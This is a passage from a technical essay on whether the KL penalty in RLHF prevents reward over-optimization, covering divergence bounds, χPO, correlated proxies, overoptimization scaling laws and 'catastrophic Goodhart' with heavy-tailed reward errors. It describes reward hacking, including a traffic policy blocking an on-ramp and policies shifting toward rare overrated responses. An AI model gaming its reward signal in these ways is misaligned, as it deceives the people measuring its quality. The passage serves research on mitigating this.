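With $\sigma = 1$ and a divergence of 8 nats, the best $\lambda$ is 4 and the bound is $8/4 + 4/2 = 4$, so the reward model can overrate such a policy by at most 4 points on average. At 32 nats, the bound is 8 points.

The previous section showed that the gain in reward on normally distributed scores grows with the same square root, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends this limit to any reward with similarly light tails. With normal scores of standard deviation 1, the best policy at 8 nats gains 4 points of proxy reward. If the errors have $\sigma = 0.6$, they account for at most 2.4 of those points, so at least 1.6 are real. The total gain and the limit on the errors' contribution grow at the same rate, so at least 40% of the best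 policy's gain would be real at any distance. The decline in quality that Stiennon and colleagues observed must therefore involve something outside these assumptions, such as larger errors, heavier tails or a policy that isn't optimal.

Setting $\lambda = 1/\beta$ and rearranging the inequality produces what is probably the best theoretical argument for the penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_{\text{true}}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\epsilon/\beta}\big].$$

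The first two terms on the right are the RLHF objective, and the last term does not depend on the policy. RLHF with a KL penalty therefore maximizes a lower bound on true reward. Theorists call this pessimism because it ranks policies by the reward they are sure to achieve. But the bound can be loose. With normal-like errors, the last term is at most $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is 5 points at $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

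### Rare errors and the chi-squared divergence

All of this requires the exponential average, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\lambda\epsilon}]$, to be finite. If the errors have heavy enough tails, it is infinite for every $\lambda$, and some of the penalty's critics start from this case. Even when the average is finite, developers can hardly measure it. For example, suppose the errors have $\sigma = 1$, and we add one kind of response that the reference gives one time in a million and the reward model overrates by 10 points. This adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared error, and a test set of a few thousand responses would almost certainly not include such a response. Yet it raises the best bound at 8 nats from 4 to about 6.6.

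Some theorists therefore prefer the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

The change in average error between the reference and the policy is the reference's average of $\epsilon(y)$ times the quantity in round brackets. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

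$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\epsilon] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\epsilon] \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\epsilon^2]}.$$

This bound needs only a finite mean squared error under the reference, which is much closer to what reward-model training controls. The one-in-a-million response barely changes that error. The chi-squared divergence protects against that response, because a policy that always gives it has a chi-squared divergence of about a million but a KL divergence of 13.8 nats.

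The disadvantage is that the chi-squared bound is much looser when errors are well behaved. A KL divergence of 8 nats implies a chi-squared divergence of at least $e^8 - 1$, or about 2,980. With a mean squared error of 1, the chi-squared bound is at least 55, compared with 4 for the KL bound. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, which used no KL penalty, a PPO policy's score from a held-out reward model peaked at a KL divergence of 27 nats from the starting model. The chi-squared divergence there is at least 600 billion, so the bound allows enormous errors even though the policy was improving up to that point.

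### A penalty designed for pessimism

Huang and colleagues build a training method, χPO, on the chi-squared bound. They assume that both responses in each labeled pair come from the reference policy, and that labelers' choices follow the true reward through the same logistic formula that reward models use. Their baseline is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains no separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for $\pi^*$ to express rewards in terms of the policy's probabilities, then fits those probabilities to the labeled comparisons. χPO replaces the log of the probability ratio in DPO's loss with the ratio plus its log, which amounts to penalizing both the KL and chi-squared divergences.

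χPO's shortfall in true reward, relative to any other policy, provably shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of labeled comparisons and $C$ is 1 plus the other policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. For χPO to do nearly as well as a good policy, the labels only need to cover that policy. Methods without χPO's pessimism generally need labels that cover every policy training might reach.

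The difference comes from how far each penalty lets a single response's probability rise. For rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to about $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy, while under χPO's penalty the limit is about $1 + 1/\beta$ times. At $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with four responses and $n = 1{,}000$ comparisons. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have probability 1/2,000. The fourth response, also worth 0, has the remaining probability. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the comparisons, and the fitted reward may then swap their values. If it does, the best policy under the KL penalty at $\beta = 0.05$ gives the worthless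 rare response 96% of the time, compared with about 0.5% under χPO's penalty at the same $\beta$.

Comparing the two methods at equal $\beta$ favors χPO because its penalty is stronger. In this example, a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.14$ brings the figure down to about 3%, with true reward only about 0.03 below that of the safe response. Huang and colleagues also give a more elaborate construction in which no value of $\beta$ makes the KL penalty work.

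Their experiment has the same limitation. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o judge its summaries against a baseline. At a standard setting of $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass over the data, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. With four passes and $\beta = 0.005$, χPO won 51.6% and DPO won 0.5%. At equal $\beta$, χPO stayed much closer to the reference in KL divergence. The results are good evidence that χPO tolerates a badly chosen $\beta$, but not that it beats a well-tuned KL penalty.

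### Correlated proxies

Huang and colleagues' guarantee assumes that labels reflect the true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume less. They call a reward function a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy encounters. In RLHF, the base policy is the reference policy. A policy optimized for such a proxy is reward hacking if its true reward is lower than the base policy's. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. By this definition, a policy whose true reward has fallen from its peak but is still higher than the base policy's is not reward hacking.

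The definition also covers rewards that people write by hand. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw suggests that the base policy can represent the behavior the designer had in mind. One of the paper's test environments is a traffic simulator that uses average speed as a proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. But a policy trained on speed alone parks a car on the highway on-ramp, so that highway traffic flows freely and the cars behind it never arrive.

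Let $c$ be the correlation, and let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the policy's gains over the base policy, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}\right).$$

The proof applies Cauchy–Schwarz to the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, which has variance $1-c^2$. In the three-response example, the correlation $c$ is 0.69. For the best policy under the KL penalty at $\beta = 1$, the theorem guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.066 (in the original units), and the actual gain is 0.070. The Donsker–Varadhan bound allows a loss of 0.09 for the same policy.

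Maximizing the right-hand side directly does better still. The resulting policy gives the good answer 88% of the time, the exploit 12% of the time, and never the useless answer. Its mean true reward is 0.76, twice the highest value that any $\beta$ achieves with a KL penalty. But setting the strength of the bound's penalty requires knowing $c$, which developers can only estimate from true rewards on a sample of responses. The bound also cannot always guarantee a gain, since Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where it never rises above zero even though some policy improves both rewards.

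### Actions and where they lead

For a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, $\pi$ in this theorem is the distribution over responses. For an agent that acts repeatedly and changes its own circumstances, the theorem uses the occupancy measure, which is the share of time the agent spends in each situation taking each action. Small changes in action can add up to a large change in occupancy. For example, in a simulator of diabetes treatment whose proxy reward emphasizes the cost of insulin, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time acts much like the base policy, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

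Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this weakness applies to KL, chi-squared and every similar divergence between action distributions. For any penalty strength, there is an environment in which a policy improves the penalized objective but does worse than the base policy. They also show that for text generated without outside input, KL divergence over actions equals KL divergence over occupancy, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. They expect the two to differ when models hold long conversations or use tools.

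They tested both divergences, over actions and over occupancy, in five environments. Besides traffic and glucose, these were a pandemic simulator, RLHF, and a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes but can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler. In the RLHF test, a 70-million-parameter reward model supplied the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter one stood in for the true reward. The table gives median true reward over five runs (higher is better), with traffic and glucose in thousands.

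| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | n/a | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | n/a | 9.17 |

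The ordinary KL penalty on actions prevented the collapse in every environment, but in the pandemic and glucose simulators it kept the policy only about as good as the base policy. In the glucose simulator, most of the improvement came from measuring occupancy instead of actions, and changing the divergence added little. Each row uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which developers could not identify without seeing the true reward.

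In RLHF, the 0.13-point advantage of chi-squared is smaller than the variation between KL runs, so the spread of results is more informative. Another language model compared each run's responses with the base policy's. The five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of these comparisons. The KL runs ranged from 12% to 54% because one of the five hacked the reward at the same penalty strength that worked for the others.

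### A smaller region, the same wrong reward

A trust region does not correct the proxy reward. Wang and colleagues argue that RLHF optimizes a misspecified objective, and that keeping the policy near the reference only limits how far it optimizes that objective. In their view, this also suppresses useful improvement and obscures the question of what the policy should maximize. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, makes a similar point using the odds formula from the previous section. When two outputs are equally likely under the reference, the penalty does not correct a wrong ranking of them.

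The penalty has no term for quality, so a KL limit can bound how often the policy hacks only relative to how often the reference does, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows. In the three-response example, the reference gives the exploit 1% of the time, and a limit of 0.30 nats still allows the policy to give it almost 16% of the time.

Defenders can answer that the penalized reward, unlike the proxy, is a lower bound on true reward, and that near the reference this bound is tight enough to be useful if the errors there are small. The strength of this answer depends on where the errors come from. Under Huang and colleagues' assumptions, more labels shrink them. But if labelers favor copied sentences or long summaries, the reward model only learns that preference more accurately from more labels, and the error is present even at a KL divergence of zero. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound allows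 for such errors through $c$, but it covers only one proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* criticizes their method for this and optimizes against the whole set of correlated proxies instead.

Wang and colleagues' alternative also changes the objective. They consider every reward function within a set distance of the proxy and measure how far the policy falls short of the best policy for each one. Training minimizes the largest shortfall, in practice by adding a bonus to some responses' rewards. With a half-billion-parameter model, the method reached a peak gain of 1.43 on the held-out reward model, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A method that discourages responses unlike the existing data reached only 0.96, which supports their complaint about lost improvement. But none of the runs included a KL penalty to the reference, so the experiment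 doesn't show that correcting the reward works better than penalizing distance. Their best version also relies on that distance, because it allows for a wider range of reward functions as the policy's KL divergence from the reference grows.

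## The penalty as a brake that acts like early stopping

Developers can keep a policy near the reference without a penalty by ending training sooner, because the policy starts at the reference and moves away as training proceeds. On the deflationary account, the KL penalty does no more than early stopping does. The main evidence for this account is an OpenAI experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

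### A reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimization takes many judgments, because the effects are small and researchers need measurements at many points in training. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human labelers with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, the response with the higher gold score was labeled as preferred. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's responses.

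They optimized with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. In best-of-$n$, the initial policy generates $n$ responses to a prompt, and the response with the highest proxy score is kept. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy produced "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 produced a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy (best-of-30,000 produced an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55), but averages over many prompts followed smooth curves.

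The setup leaves out reward hacking caused by labelers' errors. If human labelers reward the wrong thing, such as copied sentences, a gold model trained on their choices also scores it highly, and Gao and colleagues treat those scores as true reward. They name this as the setup's main limitation.

### The curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues set the initial policy's average gold score to zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, the gold score followed

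$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

for best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning. The $\beta$ with a subscript is a coefficient that the researchers fitted to their results. It has nothing to do with the penalty strength $\beta$, which was zero in the runs behind these curves.

Both formulas came from trial and error, and the second probably fails near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-$n$ formula, however, was chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

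To find the peak of each curve, we set its derivative to zero. For best-of-$n$ this gives $\alpha_{\text{bon}} - 2\beta_{\text{bon}}d = 0$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha_{\text{bon}}/2\beta_{\text{bon}}$ and its height is $\alpha_{\text{bon}}^2/4\beta_{\text{bon}}$. For reinforcement learning, the derivative is $\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d - \beta_{\text{RL}}$, which gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta_{\text{RL}}\,d^*.$$

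With made-up coefficients of $\alpha_{\text{RL}} = 0.75$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}} = 0.3$, true reward peaks at $d^* = e^{1.5} = 4.48$, or a KL divergence of 20 nats, where the policy has gained 1.34 standard deviations. The gain is 1.14 at 5 nats, 0.59 at 100 nats, and zero at about 148 nats. The curve is broad near its peak, so a run that ends anywhere between 7 and 44 nats keeps at least 90% of the maximum gain.

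The peak's location is very sensitive to the coefficients. If $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ falls from 0.3 to 0.25 in the example, the peak moves from 20 nats to 55 and its height rises to 1.85. Gao and colleagues found that $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ hardly changed. Policy size mattered much less, and a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one.

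Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true reward mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If the proxy's errors had only been independent, normally distributed noise, true reward would have risen more slowly but not fallen.

### Varying the penalty

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size at several penalty strengths. The gold score depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. With a strong penalty, the run settled early at a small divergence, and its gold score matched that of the unpenalized run at the same divergence. They describe the effect as "akin to early stopping".

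At any given divergence, however, the penalized policies had higher proxy scores, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. For this reason, Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

The extra proxy reward fits poorly with the trust-region account. Unpenalized PPO probably drifts in directions that don't affect the reward. A penalty would suppress that drift, leaving more of the divergence for changes that raise the score. If scores near the reference were reliable, some of the extra reward should have been real, but Gao and colleagues found no measurable improvement in the gold score.

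Hubinger and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that developers need to limit KL somehow, and that it matters little whether they use an explicit penalty or stop at a threshold. But they point out that a higher proxy score at the same divergence means the penalized run learned a different policy. Two policies with the same average gold score could still generalize differently.

The evidence for this result is limited. The sweep covered one policy size and one proxy size, with mostly default PPO settings, and Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Every run was also restrained by PPO's implicit penalty on movement from the recent policy, which indirectly makes the divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly. Gao and colleagues say this indirect effect seemed to cause less over-optimization than the explicit penalty,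 but they don't know why. They presumably mean that the gap between the proxy and gold scores was smaller, since the gold score at a given divergence was the same.

### An idealized case where the two coincide

In a simplified model of training, stopping early and penalizing KL produce exactly the same policy. Suppose training has no penalty and changes the policy continuously, raising each response's log-probability at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average:

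$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_t(y) = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r].$$

This is the small-step limit of the natural policy gradient, a form of gradient ascent that measures a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, whatever the change in the network's weights. If we subtract the equation for one response from the equation for another, the average cancels, so the log of their odds changes at a constant rate. At time $t$,

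$$\log\frac{\pi_t(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + t\,\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big).$$

This is the odds formula for the best penalized policy, with $t$ in place of $1/\beta$. An unpenalized run that stops at time $t$ has therefore reached the optimum for a penalty of strength $1/t$. In the three-response example, where true reward peaks near $\beta = 1.35$, a developer could get the same policy by training without a penalty and stopping at $t = 0.74$. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves the equivalence for agents that take many actions in a changing environment, as long as the policy can represent any distribution over actions in each situation.

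PPO on a large network doesn't meet these conditions. It takes finite steps along noisy gradients, and a change that favors one response also alters the probabilities of others. In Gao and colleagues' results, penalized and unpenalized runs reached different proxy rewards at the same divergence, which exact equivalence would have ruled out. So the theorem makes the brake account plausible but doesn't establish it for real training.

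The brake account predicts that runs with different values of $\beta$ lie on one curve of true reward against KL divergence. Testing this requires comparing runs at equal divergence, because after a fixed number of steps the unpenalized run will have moved further from the reference policy and may be past its peak true reward. The collapse of the unpenalized policies in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, for example, doesn't distinguish the brake account from the trust-region account, since both would predict it.

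Later work suggests that one curve may not describe every setup. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) holds that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given divergence. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from resetting the reference during training than from weakening $\beta$. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), a method that models the reward model's data directly kept improving at divergences where penalized runs had begun to fail.

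### A nat is not a fixed amount of optimization

Even if Gao and colleagues are right, the single curve holds only within one training method. Best-of-$n$ shows why. Rank the reference's possible responses to a prompt by proxy score, and let $u$ be the fraction that score no higher than a given response. For a response drawn from the reference, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ responses, $u$ has density $nu^{n-1}$, which is also the factor by which best-of-$n$ multiplies that response's probability. The KL divergence is therefore

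$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(nu^{n-1})\big] = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ under that density. Best-of-16 costs 1.8 nats, best-of-1,000 costs 5.9, and even best-of-60,000 costs only 10.

The derivation assumes that responses form a continuum, so no two samples are the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is in general only an upper bound. If the reference has two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. For long responses the formula is usually accurate. They show that its error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely response. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta$ at one in a billion, the error is no more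 than 0.002 nats.

Best-of-$n$ also comes close to the highest reward any policy can get at the same divergence. When scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 responses scores 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on average, at a divergence of 5.9 nats. The optimal policy at that divergence would average 3.44 standard deviations above the mean.

Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed much more KL than best-of-$n$, both to improve true reward and to over-optimize. Best-of-$n$ searches close to the initial policy, whereas each PPO step starts from wherever the last one ended, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or the true reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behavior a great deal. When compared at equal proxy reward instead of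 equal divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak in gold score. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be far too loose or too tight for another.

### The same hump without a reward model

DPO and related methods include the reference and $\beta$ in the loss itself, which might seem to protect them better. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, that apply other loss functions to the same probability ratios. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, at seven values of $\beta$. Instead of using a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

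With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Runs with a weak constraint often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the divergence kept increasing. Stopping those runs early would have avoided the decline, which the constraint in the loss did not prevent.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which is the best-of-$n$ formula, did about as well, so the result is good evidence that win rates rise and then fall but only weak evidence for the logarithm. Rafailov and colleagues also found that the same $\beta$ didn't always keep the policy equally close to the reference. IPO generally reached lower divergences than DPO under the same constraint and seemed to over-optimize less. The 1-billion-parameter model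 moved much further from the reference than the larger ones, and its win rate started to decline almost at once. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, policy size had made little difference to the peak.

The trouble arises partly because these losses compare probability ratios only for responses in the dataset, so they never measure the KL divergence on the policy's own responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two labels, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. If the reference gives those two equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. The policy could split all its probability evenly between them, or it could give almost all of it to the third response, which no one has rated, and split the rest evenly. In a small simulated task, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods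 moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

### Braking without seeing the peak

In these experiments, researchers could see where the true reward peaked. Developers mostly can't, so even a mere brake is useful to them. If the divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, then $d$ grows in proportion to the number of steps. In the made-up example, an unpenalized run that takes 50% more steps than it needed to reach the 20-nat peak ends at 45 nats, with a gain of 1.20 instead of 1.34. One that takes twice as many steps as it needed ends at 80 nats, with a gain of 0.83. With a suitable penalty, the policy settles at some divergence and the extra steps do little harm.

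Ending training at a set divergence from the reference policy would give the same protection as the penalty. Developers could also specify the limit directly in nats, which they can't do with a fixed $\beta$. Neither method helps them choose that limit.

The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is not much help in predicting how well a policy trained against it will do. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained 4-billion-parameter policies to write stories, using language models as judges and a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. With a trained judge that reasons before its verdict, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 Elo, a scale based on pairwise comparisons, and fell to 501 by step 460. With an untrained version of the same judge, the peak was lower but the rating at that step was 542, so which judge was better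 depended on when training ended. The judges that reason first were also more accurate on held-out stories at every size than judges that answer directly, but they led to a lower peak in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause.

The amount of preference data is a more promising guide. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analyze a model in which responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they prove that no policy can gain more than

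$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of them relevant, and the data can do no more than identify the best of those. They conclude that the budget should grow with the logarithm of $pM$. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only 2.3 more nats.

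In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted scaling explained 97% to 99% of the variation. But they optimized by best-of-$n$ and by reweighting the reference's responses, which both use KL efficiently. Even with $p = 1$, 100,000 comparisons would give a limit of about 12 nats, while Wang and colleagues' PPO policy kept improving up to 27 nats. For PPO, the formula may show how a KL budget should change with more data, but it doesn't give the size of the budget.

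Collecting new labels partway through training could raise the peak of the curve, whereas choosing the right limit only gets a developer to the existing peak. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect of repeated labeling by assuming that the coefficients stay the same after each round and that the distances $d$ add up. In the made-up example, two rounds of 5 nats would each gain 1.14, for a total of 2.27 (summed before rounding), and would leave the policy 20 nats from its starting point. A single round ending at the same 20 nats gains 1.34. Gao and colleagues did not test those assumptions, and they expect the formula to break down when the rounds become very short.

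## The case that a small KL divergence guarantees nothing

The bounds behind the trust-region account require the reward model's errors to have a finite exponential average, and they help only if developers are happy for the trained policy to stay close to the reference policy. Two papers prove that when one of these conditions fails, a policy can stay within a few nats of the reference and still do what the penalty was supposed to prevent. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) drops only the first condition, letting the reward model make rare, enormous errors. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) keeps the reward within fixed limits and drops the condition on the reference policy instead. It is less clear how far either proof applies to the models developers train today.

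### Enormous errors at almost no cost

Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability, under the reference, that the reward model overrates a response by more than $t$ points. The errors are heavy-tailed if $\bar F(t)$ falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $e^{at}\bar F(t)$ grows without limit for every positive $a$. Errors that follow a power law such as $\bar F(t) = 1/t^2$ are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential errors are light-tailed.

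Suppose $\bar F(t) = 1/t^2$ for $t \ge 1$. The average error is then 2, and the errors above any threshold $t$ average $2t$. Consider a policy that gives responses with errors above $t$ a total probability of $10/t$, and otherwise keeps the reference's proportions. Those responses add $10/t \times 2t = 20$ to the average error, whatever the threshold. At $t = 1{,}000$, their total probability rises from one in a million to 1%, and the divergence is

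$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.092 - 0.010 = 0.082 \text{ nats}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gains about 20 points of proxy reward for a penalty of 0.008. Raising the threshold to $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ reduces the KL divergence needed for the same gain to 0.00015 nats. If the policy instead gives errors above this threshold a total probability of 0.1%, the average error rises by about 2,000, with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats.

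For a gain proportional to $c$, the policy moves a probability of $c/t$ into the tail above the threshold $t$, which adds at most about $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$ nats of KL divergence. Errors are heavy-tailed exactly when the logarithm grows more slowly than any positive multiple of $t$, at least along some sequence of thresholds, so for these errors the divergence can be made arbitrarily small. With exponential errors, $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$, the logarithm equals $t$ and the divergence stays near $c$. Raising the average error by 10 points at $t = 1{,}000$ then requires 9.9 nats, and a higher threshold doesn't reduce that.

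Kwa and colleagues extend the result from distributions of scores to language models. They multiply each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that depends only on the response's score. The KL divergence between the new distribution and the reference policy is then the same whether it is measured over responses or over scores. A language model can reproduce any distribution over texts by giving each next token the right conditional probability, so a policy with the new distribution exists.

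Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, a policy's average true reward approaches the reference policy's as the KL divergence goes to zero. Together, the two results show that a policy can have arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL penalty, and no more true reward than the reference. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

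"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result. At $t = 1{,}000$, the policy still behaves like the reference 99% of the time. If each of the remaining responses is one point worse than the average response, mean true reward falls by only 0.01. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), which also proves that Goodhart's law depends on the tail of the errors, distinguishes a weak form, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The result at vanishing divergence is weak in this sense unless the overrated responses are disastrous. In the discussion under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the forum post that introduced the result, one reply from the authors' side argues that the outcome depends mostly on how good the most overrated responses are, and that there is little reason to expect them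 to be good.

### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result for the case where true reward and error are both light-tailed and independent under the reference policy, and true reward has no upper limit. In that case, the true reward of the best penalized policy rises without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

In the formula for that policy, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the product of $e^{r_{\text{true}}/\beta}$ and $e^{\epsilon/\beta}$. If the errors are independent of true reward and the second factor has a finite average, that average is the same at every level of true reward and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. True reward then has the same distribution as if developers had trained on it directly with the same $\beta$. The errors only add divergence, because the policy moves toward overrated responses as well as good ones. *Whether or Where?*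 (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for best-of-$n$ sampling, where true quality approaches its maximum as $n$ grows if the errors are independent and normally distributed.

Independence is a lot to ask of a reward model. One that overrates long summaries makes larger errors on a particular kind of response, and that kind may be better or worse than average. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption seems false in practice, and they show that an obvious weaker version fails. Suppose true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exactly right about unusually good and unusually bad responses. For responses within one standard deviation of the mean, it adds normal noise with a variance of 4. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet almost all the highest scores go to mediocre responses with lucky noise. However high a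 score we require, average true reward levels off. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but working through the example gives 1.)

Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, even though open reward models look light-tailed. They also say OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and finds that lighter tails can leave less of the true goal at the same proxy threshold. So a developer who has shown that a reward model's errors are light-tailed has ruled out one failure, but can't conclude that more optimization under a KL penalty will keep helping.

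### The tails of real reward models

A model with a limited context can write only finitely many texts, so one of them has the highest score and no real reward model is heavy-tailed in the strict sense. In practice, the risk depends on how quickly scores rise as responses become rarer. Shifting toward a rare exploit improves the penalized objective if the exploit's extra score exceeds $\beta$ times the number of nats by which the policy must raise its log-probability. With heavy tails, the extra score eventually exceeds this penalty at any $\beta$.

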